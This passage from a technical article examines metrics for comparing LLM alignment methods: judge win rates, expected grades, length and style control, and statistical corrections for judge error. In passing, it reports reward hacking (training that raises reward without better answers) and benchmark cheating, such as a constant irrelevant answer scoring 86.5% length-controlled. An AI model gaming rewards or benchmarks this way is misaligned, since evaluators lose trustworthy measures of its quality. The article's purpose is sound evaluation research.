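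But SimPO may have made the models worse at something. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the Mistral model scored 42.8% after DPO and 22.1% after SimPO. The Llama model scored 76.4% and 56.6%, respectively. MT-Bench includes reasoning questions, while Lin and colleagues found that only 3% of AlpacaEval's tasks are mathematics. SimPO could therefore have improved everyday answers and damaged mathematical reasoning, which seems at least as plausible an explanation as noise. Both benchmarks would then be accurate for the tasks they test.

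The 1-to-10 scale can still be a reasonable choice. WildBench's score put about 7 of the 91 model pairs in the wrong order, only slightly more than AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate did, and cost a third or a quarter as much to run as the pairwise version. It also averages over 1,024 tasks, far more than MT-Bench has.

### Using the judge's probabilities

Many of the ties between grades come from the way evaluators read them. A language model chooses its next word from a probability distribution, so a judge gives every possible grade some probability before it writes one down. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely grade. The alternative is the expected grade:

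expected grade = sum of (grade × its probability)

Suppose the judge gives answer A a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. The most likely grade is 7 for both, a tie, but the expected grade is 7.45 for A and 6.9 for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with four judges from 2024, on single grades and on direct comparisons. The expected value was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases. These are the RewardBench results for single grades from 1 to 9:

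| Judge | Accuracy, most likely grade | Accuracy, expected grade | Pairs tied on most likely grade | Tied pairs that the expected grade gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Breaking ties explains almost all of the gain. GPT-4o's grades tied on 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as half correct, so getting 72% of those pairs right adds 17% × (72% − 50%) = 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. On the other pairs, the two ways of reading the grade were about equally accurate.

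Asking for a finer grade does not replace using the expected grade. When GPT-4o graded from 1 to 99 instead of on a shorter scale, its most likely grades tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The expected grade also became slightly less accurate.

The same idea helps when a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, counting the two verdicts produces a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives A a 65% chance. When Llama 3.1 8B chose between better, tie and worse, combining the probabilities before picking a verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. AlpacaEval 2 records a probability for each judgment, so its win rate reflects the size of each preference.

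Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before grading removes much of the spread in its grades. With an explanation, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a judge has argued for a 7, it gives almost all the probability to 7. With expected grades, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But the smaller judges usually needed the explanation when they chose the better of two answers without grading them. A team that uses a reasoning judge could sample several complete judgments and average them, though Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

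The main weakness is that a probability measures the judge's confidence, which can be high even when the difference is trivial. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, the judge may give the clean one a 95% chance of being better. It may give the same 95% to a correct medical answer over a dangerous one. Expected grades have less of this problem than pairwise probabilities because the grades can be far apart, but only if the judge uses enough of the scale.

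### Reward-model margins

A reward model's scores lie on a continuous scale, so ties are rare. To compare models A and B, a team averages the difference between their rewards on the same prompts:

mean margin = average of r(A's answer) − r(B's answer)

The reward model's training data usually records only which of two answers people chose, not how strongly they preferred it. The sizes come from the Bradley-Terry model, under which a margin of 0.4 means that people would choose the first answer about 60% of the time and a margin of 3 means about 95%. If the Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong, the reward model can still order answers well but get the gaps between them wrong, and a few extreme margins can then dominate the average.

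One remedy is to convert each margin to a probability before averaging, which limits the influence of any one prompt. Sood does this with a constant, β, fitted to a small sample of trusted labels:

estimated win rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin))

For the GPT-4.1 nano scores, β was 4.26, so a gap of 0.1 between two scores means a 60% chance of winning and a gap of 0.5 means 89%. The fit was weak, with a Brier score of 0.223, compared with 0.25 for giving every pair a 50% chance. The conversion also needs trusted labels for the kind of answers being compared, since a β fitted to one set of models may not suit another.

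A reward model is riskiest as a metric when it resembles the one used in training, because training can raise the reward without improving the answers, as Gao and colleagues showed.

### Log-probability margins and ranking accuracy

All of the metrics so far need a judge or a reward model to assess new answers. A team can avoid this by testing the trained model on pairs that people have already labelled. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

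log-probability margin = log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻)

ranking accuracy = share of pairs with P(y⁺) ≥ P(y⁻)

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari et al., 2026) reports the average margin alongside win rate. Its method lets β, a constant in standard DPO, vary to reflect that people hold some preferences more strongly than others. The paper measures margins on 425 held-out examples from each dataset because win rates depend on randomly generated answers and an LLM judge, whereas the margin gives the same result every time and is based on human labels.

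However, the average margin measures how strongly the model separates two answers, which may have little to do with how strongly people prefer one over the other. Imai and colleagues point out that alignment datasets don't record the strength of a preference. A model can also double every margin without changing the order of any pair. Since β affects how far training pushes answers apart, a larger average margin could simply reflect a different β.

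Length also distorts both metrics. An answer's total probability is the product of its word probabilities, so long answers tend to have low ones, yet people tend to prefer longer answers. When Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr 7B DPO on one dataset, its ranking accuracy was 42%, worse than guessing. Adjusting the probabilities for length raised it to 54%. But a model doesn't choose its answers by length-adjusted probability, so it is unclear what the adjusted figure means for its behaviour. SimPO would have an advantage over DPO on the adjusted metric because it trains on length-adjusted probabilities.

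Ranking accuracy doesn't measure most of what DPO does. DPO's margin compares the trained model with the reference model, so it can grow while the trained model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through DPO training. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly, even though the margins had been growing throughout.

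They derived how hard it is to correct a pair. Let c be how much higher the reference model's log-probability is for the rejected answer than for the preferred one. The ranking becomes correct only when the DPO loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(β × c)

The DPO loss starts at 0.69 on every pair. In some pairs, the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability than the preferred one, by a gap c. With β = 0.1 and c = 50, which is possible for long answers, the loss has to fall to 0.007 before the trained model ranks the pair correctly. Such rankings are hard to reverse, so two methods can have similar ranking accuracy mainly because they started from the same reference model.

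Ranking accuracy rises with win rate only while a model stays close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues saw this during a single pass of DPO training. The loss on test data kept improving while win rate fell, so the loss did not reveal the decline. In a second experiment, they varied how strongly the reference model influenced the objective, and ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when that influence was strong.

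One likely reason is that the model didn't write the labelled answers. A model can learn to tell good answers from bad ones in a dataset and still write poor answers of its own. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It is better for finding out what training has changed. Before using it as an easier substitute for win rate, a team should check that the two still rise and fall together for every method in the comparison.

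### When win rate is the only option

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that this problem goes beyond ranking accuracy. They prove that, among metrics that compare a model with an anchor, only a form of win rate respects both the preferences in a dataset and how often each prompt and answer occurs. The data in their proof consists of prompts, pairs of answers and a binary label for the better answer.

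Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt, one fixed answer from the model and one from the anchor. If p is the probability that the label favours the model's answer, the metric must equal h(p) for some strictly increasing function h, so an answer that is more likely to be preferred always scores higher.

Prevalence-consistency requires that if a model answers like model 1 70% of the time and like model 2 30% of the time, its score is 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors.

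Any evaluation is a mixture of simple cases, so the two conditions together leave only one possible form:

metric = average of h(p) over prompts, the model's answers and the anchor's answers

With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h give more weight to some differences in probability than to others. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to the anchor's 60% of the time on each of two prompts, and prefer model B's 99% of the time on one and 20% on the other. A leads by ordinary win rate, 60% to 59.5%. If h converts probabilities to log-odds, B leads, 1.60 to 0.41. The theorem allows both results and gives no reason to choose between them.

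Using a different h requires knowing p for each pair of answers. With a single win or loss per prompt, p can only be estimated as 1 or 0, and any finite h rescales the ordinary win rate. A team needs several judgments of each pair, or a judge's probabilities, before h makes any difference. The team also has to apply h to each p before averaging. Converting the overall win rate to Elo points breaks the rule about mixtures, although models compared with the same anchor stay in the same order.

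The theorem shows what is wrong with some of the alternatives. Ranking accuracy fails because it uses a fixed set of answers, which the model might almost never write. Average reward passes only if the Bradley-Terry model holds, and then it equals the average log-odds of beating the anchor plus a constant. A metric based on a model's worst 10% of answers fails the rule about mixtures, though a team concerned with safety might have good reason to use it.

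Graded labels, however, contain information that binary labels lack. Suppose everyone would agree with each verdict in the opening example, so that p is 1 on A's 60 wins and 0 on its 40 losses. A then comes out ahead under every permitted h, however bad its losses are. If people instead disagree more about smaller gaps, so that p is 60% on the narrow wins and 5% on the heavy losses, A's average is only 38%. Probabilities can therefore substitute for preference sizes only when people disagree more about smaller differences.

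WildBench's reward follows the rule about mixtures but violates preference-consistency. If 60% of judges find an answer slightly better and 40% find it much worse, its reward is −0.10. Another answer that 55% find slightly better and 45% find slightly worse gets +0.05, although fewer judges prefer it. By Zhang and Ranganath's definition, this ranking contradicts the preferences. Someone who cares about the size of a preference would object that the definition ignores how much better or worse the judges found each answer. The theorem is correct for binary data, but it isn't a reason to collect only binary data.

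Sood defends win rate on more practical grounds, arguing that discarding the size of a preference loses little if the size was mostly false precision. In the GPT-4.1 nano data, GPT-5 also chose the higher-scored answer in 73.6% of pairs with different scores, even though the scores themselves were poor. But those pairs mix answers to different prompts. Only 49 comparisons used the same prompt, and 23 of them were ties. The judge got 22 of the other 26 right, but 18 of the 26 were against a deliberately unhelpful model. It got four of the remaining eight right, so this sample gives no evidence that the judge could order similar models.

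When comparing alignment methods, it makes sense to fix the weights in advance, collect graded verdicts or expected grades, and report both the win rate and the mean difference. If the two results point in opposite directions, as in the opening example, the team should read the heavy losses. Forty answers that are slightly too brief could receive the same grades as forty that give dangerous advice, but only the dangerous advice would be a good reason to reject the model.

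## Removing the effects of length, style and judge error

A metric can clearly separate two sets of answers for the wrong reason. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions and compared those answers with its standard ones. Its win rate was 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. On 805 prompts, 64.3% is more than eight standard errors above 50%, so noise can't explain the difference, but the model was the same throughout.

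Preference training can have the same effect as a request for detail. If the judge that labels the training pairs tends to choose long answers, the model learns to write them, and a similar judge then rates them higher in the evaluation.

### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues correct for length in two steps. They fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts from several things, including length, and then use it to predict what the verdicts would be if both answers were equally long. For each prompt, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the anchor's is

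σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The sum has three terms:

- The model term, θ, is the model's strength relative to the anchor.
- The length term is φ × tanh(d/s). Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the anchor's, s is the standard deviation of d across prompts, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh makes extra length matter less and less: the first standard deviation adds 0.76 and the second only 0.20.
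- The prompt term is ψ × γ, where γ is how easy the anchor is to beat on that prompt and ψ is how much this matters for the model in question.

Setting d to zero removes the length term, which leaves

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ + ψ × γ)

Suppose the fit gives θ = −0.3, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 1. Here are the predictions for three invented prompts:

| Prompt | γ | d/s | Length term | Chance of winning, actual lengths | Chance of winning, equal lengths |
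|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 72% | 55% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 58% | 43% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 39% | 31% |
| Average | | | | 56% | 43% |

On these prompts, the model beats the anchor with the answers it wrote but would lose to it at equal length.

The values of γ come from a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 at the time. The other three numbers come only from the 805 verdicts on the evaluated model, so adding a model doesn't change earlier scores. A team with its own prompts would need results from several models to estimate γ, or could drop the prompt term and accept a less precise estimate.

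The fit also includes a small penalty on φ to make the correction harder for developers to exploit. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The penalty reduced this to 12.2%, which is still far too high. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2025) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt.

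The penalty may also weaken the correction for some honest methods. The estimate of φ depends on comparing prompts where the model's answer was much longer than the anchor's with prompts where it wasn't. If a method lengthens every answer by about the same amount, the length difference varies little between prompts, and most of the advantage from length could stay in θ.

### How much of the length effect it removes

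Dubois and colleagues repeated the test of instructions with several models. The table gives each model's win rate when they asked for concise answers and when they asked for detail:

| Model | Raw, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
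| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral and much less well for the last two models. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its length-controlled win rate by 5 points over its standard answers, enough to match GPT-4's standard answers. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

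In March 2024, length control also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Xu and colleagues also found a large rise, but only to 95%, and Li and colleagues' length-controlled figure was 92%. All of these tests used mostly unrelated models, so they don't establish that length control ranks DPO variants correctly.

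A similar regression can adjust average scores. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) models the judge's score as a sum of effects for the method, the base model and the length of the text, then sets the length effect to zero. If scores rise by 0.2 points for every extra 100 words and one method's answers are 150 words longer than another's, the adjustment reduces its lead by 0.3 points.

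### When longer answers are better answers

Suppose preference training teaches a model to show the steps of a calculation. Its answers become longer but also more useful, because readers can check them. The regression cannot separate a judge's preference for the steps from a preference for length, so the correction removes part of a real gain. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a team wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

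The choice between raw and length-controlled win rate can decide which method comes first. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used reward models to label preference pairs, with several ways of reducing the reward models' bias, and trained models on the pairs with DPO. One way was to subtract a penalty for each character. Another was their own method, CIRM, which neutralises the parts of the reward model whose activity tracks length, bold text and other surface features. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with one of the reward models:

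| Training | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| DPO, unmodified reward | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| DPO, length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| DPO, CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 | 7.53 |

The length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 points and lowered the raw win rate by 7. The two rates moved in opposite directions in all four combinations of base model and reward model. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the penalty punishes long answers more than necessary. If so, the length-controlled win rate doesn't show the resulting harm. The anchor's answers average about 2,050 characters, so the length-controlled win rate of 44.5% estimates how well the model would do if its answers were nearly 500 characters longer. The comparison between CIRM and the unmodified reward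 is easier to interpret because CIRM is ahead on both win rates and the answers are about equally long.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2. The paper calls length correction the likely cause, since the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the model it was compared with. Comparing the two models' raw win rates would test this explanation.

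Another weakness is that φ is the same for every prompt, although a long answer may suit a request for a travel guide but not a request for a title. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a related problem in reward models, where calibrating for length across all prompts together could remove the overall correlation between reward and length but leave or overcorrect the effect of length among answers to the same prompt.

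It makes sense to report raw and length-controlled win rates together, along with average answer lengths. If the two rates disagree, the team can ask both models for answers of about the same length, say 200 words, and have the judge compare them. The length-controlled rate is a prediction of how such a comparison would turn out, and this test runs it on real answers, although the models may differ in how well they follow the length instruction.

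### Style control in Chatbot Arena

People also respond to length and formatting, so human votes have a similar problem. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The style features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The length difference between answers A and B is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). An extra 20 tokens therefore gives a difference of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

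AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model. Style control estimates one set of coefficients from the votes on all models, so it can correct for length even when a model's answers are always long.

Length had by far the largest effect. When LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, published the adjusted rankings, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes a style-control step for the company's own leaderboard of human votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends Arena's version to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds.

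Style control has the same weakness as length control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Their data comes from observed votes, not from an experiment that varied only length.

Dubois and colleagues measured the 0.98 correlation against an Arena ranking from before style control, which reflected voters' preference for longer answers. The improved correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored longer answers more than the voters did. It isn't evidence that a ranking with no length effect is closest to what people want.

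### Judge preferences and SOS-Bench

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether methods that judges prefer also do better on tests with known answers. They combined 19 existing benchmarks, totaling 152,380 items, into SOS-Bench. They used world knowledge as a proxy for honesty, instruction following for helpfulness, and safety tests for harmlessness.

The three parts differ greatly in size. Safety has about 129,000 items, world knowledge 22,550 and instruction following 740, so instruction-following scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The knowledge part also includes mathematics, coding and reasoning. It is a weak measure of honesty, because a model can know a fact and still mislead people about it.

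Feuer and colleagues compared preference-training methods applied to a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on a dataset called UltraChat:

| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
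| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

Every method at least doubled the Arena-Hard score, while the other measures changed by a few points, often downwards. The Arena-Hard ranking of the five methods is almost the reverse of their rankings on knowledge and instruction following, with a Spearman correlation of −0.9 for each. The safety ranking agreed somewhat better with the judge's, since IPO came first on both. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and most of the instruction-following gaps are within the margin of error. Still, this test is closer to a real comparison of alignment methods than most tests of judges, which use unrelated models.

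With two other fine-tuning datasets, DPO again lowered knowledge, by 1.0 and 1.8 points, and raised Arena-Hard, by 8.1 and 22.8 points. Safety rose by 0.4 and 5.0 points, and the larger gain came with the larger Arena-Hard gain. The paper's claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with its concrete measures is therefore too strong for safety. Its figures are also not entirely consistent, because another table lists the UltraChat model with a starting Arena-Hard score of 9.2 and a safety score of 48.5 after DPO. That safety score turns a small loss into a small gain.

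To find out what the judge responded to, Feuer and colleagues asked it for an overall preference and for ratings of style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style drives the overall score, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise its ratings on every criterion.

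Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers altered one model's answers and had them judged again. Making a salient fact wrong in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The changes differ in size, since one wrong fact can leave most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. But a judge that penalizes brevity far more than a factual error is a poor guide to honesty. A team that claims its method makes a model more honest or safer should test for honesty or safety directly, as well as reporting a win rate.

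### How random judge error shrinks differences

Even a judge with no preference for style makes mistakes, and these make methods look more alike. Suppose people prefer A on a share w of prompts, and the judge gets the winner wrong with probability e, whichever answer is better. A wins in the judge's verdicts when people prefer A and the judge is right, or when people prefer B and the judge is wrong:

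observed win rate = w × (1 − e) + (1 − w) × e = e + w × (1 − 2e)

If w is 60% and e is 0.2, the observed win rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 56%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6, a factor of 1 − 2e. The number of prompts needed to detect a lead grows as one over its square, so the team needs 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many:

| Judge error rate | A true 60% appears as | Prompts needed, relative to a perfect judge |
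|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 56% | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 54% | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 52% | 25 times |

The 0.3 row may be realistic for similar alignment methods, because GPT-4 agrees with people only around 70% of the time when models are closely matched. But people also disagree with one another, so the judge's error rate is probably below 0.3.

If a judge is right more than half the time and errs equally often in both directions, its errors shrink a lead without reversing it. Unequal error rates can create a false lead. Let sensitivity be the probability that the judge chooses A when people prefer A, and specificity the probability that it chooses B when people prefer B. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge chooses A 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) even when people prefer each method equally often. Adding prompts doesn't remove this false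 lead and makes it more statistically significant.

Small details in the judge's prompt can cause one-sided errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example verdicts shown to a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions. Examples skewed towards acceptance raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal skew towards rejection left the judge's verdicts close to human ones. The paper did not test pairwise judges.

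### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can reverse the calculation. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, originally from medical screening:

corrected win rate = (observed win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the correction gives (0.56 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.60, the true win rate. In practice, people have to label a sample to measure how often the judge is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The correction reduced the bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide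 to separate similar methods.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error, then removes it:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts + (people's win rate − judge's win rate on labelled prompts)

Suppose the judge prefers A on 56% of 1,000 unlabelled prompts. On another 200 prompts, the judge prefers A 57% of the time and people prefer A 61% of the time. The estimate of how often people would prefer A is then 56 + (61 − 57) = 60%.

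A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and relies on the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

corrected win rate = people's win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts − judge's win rate on labelled prompts)

λ is the weight that minimizes the standard error. If the judge's verdicts were uncorrelated with the human labels, λ would be zero and the estimate would use only those labels.

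Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each estimator. Applied to a true win rate of 60% and a judge that is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, their formulas give these results:

| Estimate | Expected result | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 prompts | 56% | 1.6 points | 53% to 59% |
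| People alone, 200 prompts | 60% | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |
| Rogan-Gladen, both sets | 60% | 5.4 points | 49% to 71% |
| PPI, both sets | 60% | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |
| PPI++, both sets | 60% | 2.9 points | 54% to 66% |

The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it misses the true value. All the corrections widen it, and with a judge this inaccurate, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than using the 200 human labels alone. PPI++ does best, with the precision of about 280 human labels. Even unlimited judge verdicts would raise that only to about 310. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that for verdicts with two outcomes, PPI++ is as precise as a correction of this kind can be in large samples, so another formula won't help much. Lowering the judge's error rate to 10% would help more, giving the same labels and verdicts the precision of about 420 human labels.

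Even in the most favourable case, when the true win rate is near 50%, the Rogan-Gladen correction improves on human labels alone only if the judge's error rate is below about 15%. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges met this condition on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval.

In this example, if the judge's errors are equal in both directions, a team that only wants to know which method is better gains nothing from correction. The uncorrected 56% is 3.8 standard errors above 50%, and the PPI++ estimate is 3.4 standard errors above it. But without human labels, the team can't tell whether the 56% comes from a better method or from one-sided errors.

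These corrections move the result towards what the labellers prefer, including their biases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgments are an unreliable gold standard because annotators can defer to authority or overlook misinformation. If the labellers also favour long answers, PPI can restore an advantage that length control would have removed. Before collecting labels, a team should therefore decide whether to estimate what people prefer or what they would prefer if the answers were equally long.

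### When the judge errs differently on two methods

A judge's error rates can differ between methods, so correcting every method with rates measured on just one can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each truly beats an anchor 50% of the time. The judge is right 80% of the time on A, whichever answer is better. B writes longer answers, so the judge correctly scores 90% of its wins but only 70% of its losses. The observed win rates are 50% for A and 60% for B. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A leaves A at 50% but raises B to (0.60 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 67%, which widens B's false lead from 10 points to 17.

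Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real judges. They marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, which have an answer key, so the true difference is known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
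| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ gave the right direction but too large a lead.

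In mathematics, where the models were almost tied, using shared error rates still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points, even though the models' J values did not differ significantly. A test for equal error rates can therefore miss a difference large enough to make one model falsely appear better.

These are capability questions and models from different companies. Alignment methods applied to the same base model may produce answers that differ in fewer ways that affect the judge, but the answers often differ in length and formatting, which mislead judges. Labelling a random sample of each method's own answers is safer. When two methods are compared directly, one labelled sample of their paired answers is enough because it measures the judge's errors on that comparison, but each new pairing needs new labels.

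Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and saying whether the models share a labelled sample. If J is low or differs clearly between the models, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

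## Breaking up an average that hides gains and losses

Suppose a team tests a model on 500 harmful prompts, which it should refuse, and 500 harmless ones, which it should answer. After training with an old method, the model responds correctly to 80% of the harmful prompts and 90% of the harmless ones. After training with a new method, the figures are 90% and 80%. Both methods average 85%, which hides the difference between them. But each 10-point change is about 4.5 standard errors, so both changes are almost certainly real. The new method has probably taught the model to refuse more often.

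More prompts wouldn't help, because the true difference between the averages is zero. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in ten were harmful, the new method would lower the average from 89% to 81%.

A win rate can also hide gains and losses within each verdict. If an answer becomes safer but less accurate, the judge still gives one overall preference, so the two changes may cancel out.

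### Five dimensions instead of one

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They measured five dimensions:

- factuality, or how accurate and complete an answer is
- conciseness
- safety, which combines harmful answers, needless refusals and a general rating of harmlessness
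- proactivity, or whether a refusal also offers guidance or a safe alternative
- diversity, or how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

For every dimension except diversity, the main judge was Llama 3.1 70B, which compared each answer with a reference answer on each criterion separately. The metric is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = 100 × (wins + ties) / n

The win-or-tie rate counts ties in full, so a model that ties with the reference on every prompt scores 100%, the same as one that always wins. The usual win rate would give them 50% and 100%. The win-or-tie rate can therefore be used to count answers that fall short of the reference, but not to detect improvements beyond the reference.

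These are the results on prompts from outside the training distribution. The factuality, conciseness and diversity scores come from the AlpacaEval instructions, the proactivity score comes from the harmful prompts in the BeaverTails dataset, and the safety score uses both. The last column is the unweighted mean of the five scores.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety | Diversity | Mean |
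|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 60.2 | 53.6 | 46.6 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 86.2 | 53.6 | 60.2 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 91.7 | 52.2 | 59.8 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 71.2 | 55.9 | 51.2 |

PPO and DPO have almost the same mean score but differ by 30 points on conciseness and 17 on proactivity. Janiak and colleagues link both differences to the length of DPO's responses, which adds unnecessary material to ordinary answers but leaves room for guidance after a refusal.

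The diversity score, an average of three measures, also hides a change. The combined scores are similar, but by the measure that compares the answers' meanings, every preference-training method except ORPO generally made answers less varied.

Testing outside the training distribution also separated the methods much better. On factuality, the four methods were within 3.2 points of one another on familiar prompts, which is not significant. On AlpacaEval, KTO led PPO by 8 points, or 3.3 standard errors. The contrast was larger for the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with:

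| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

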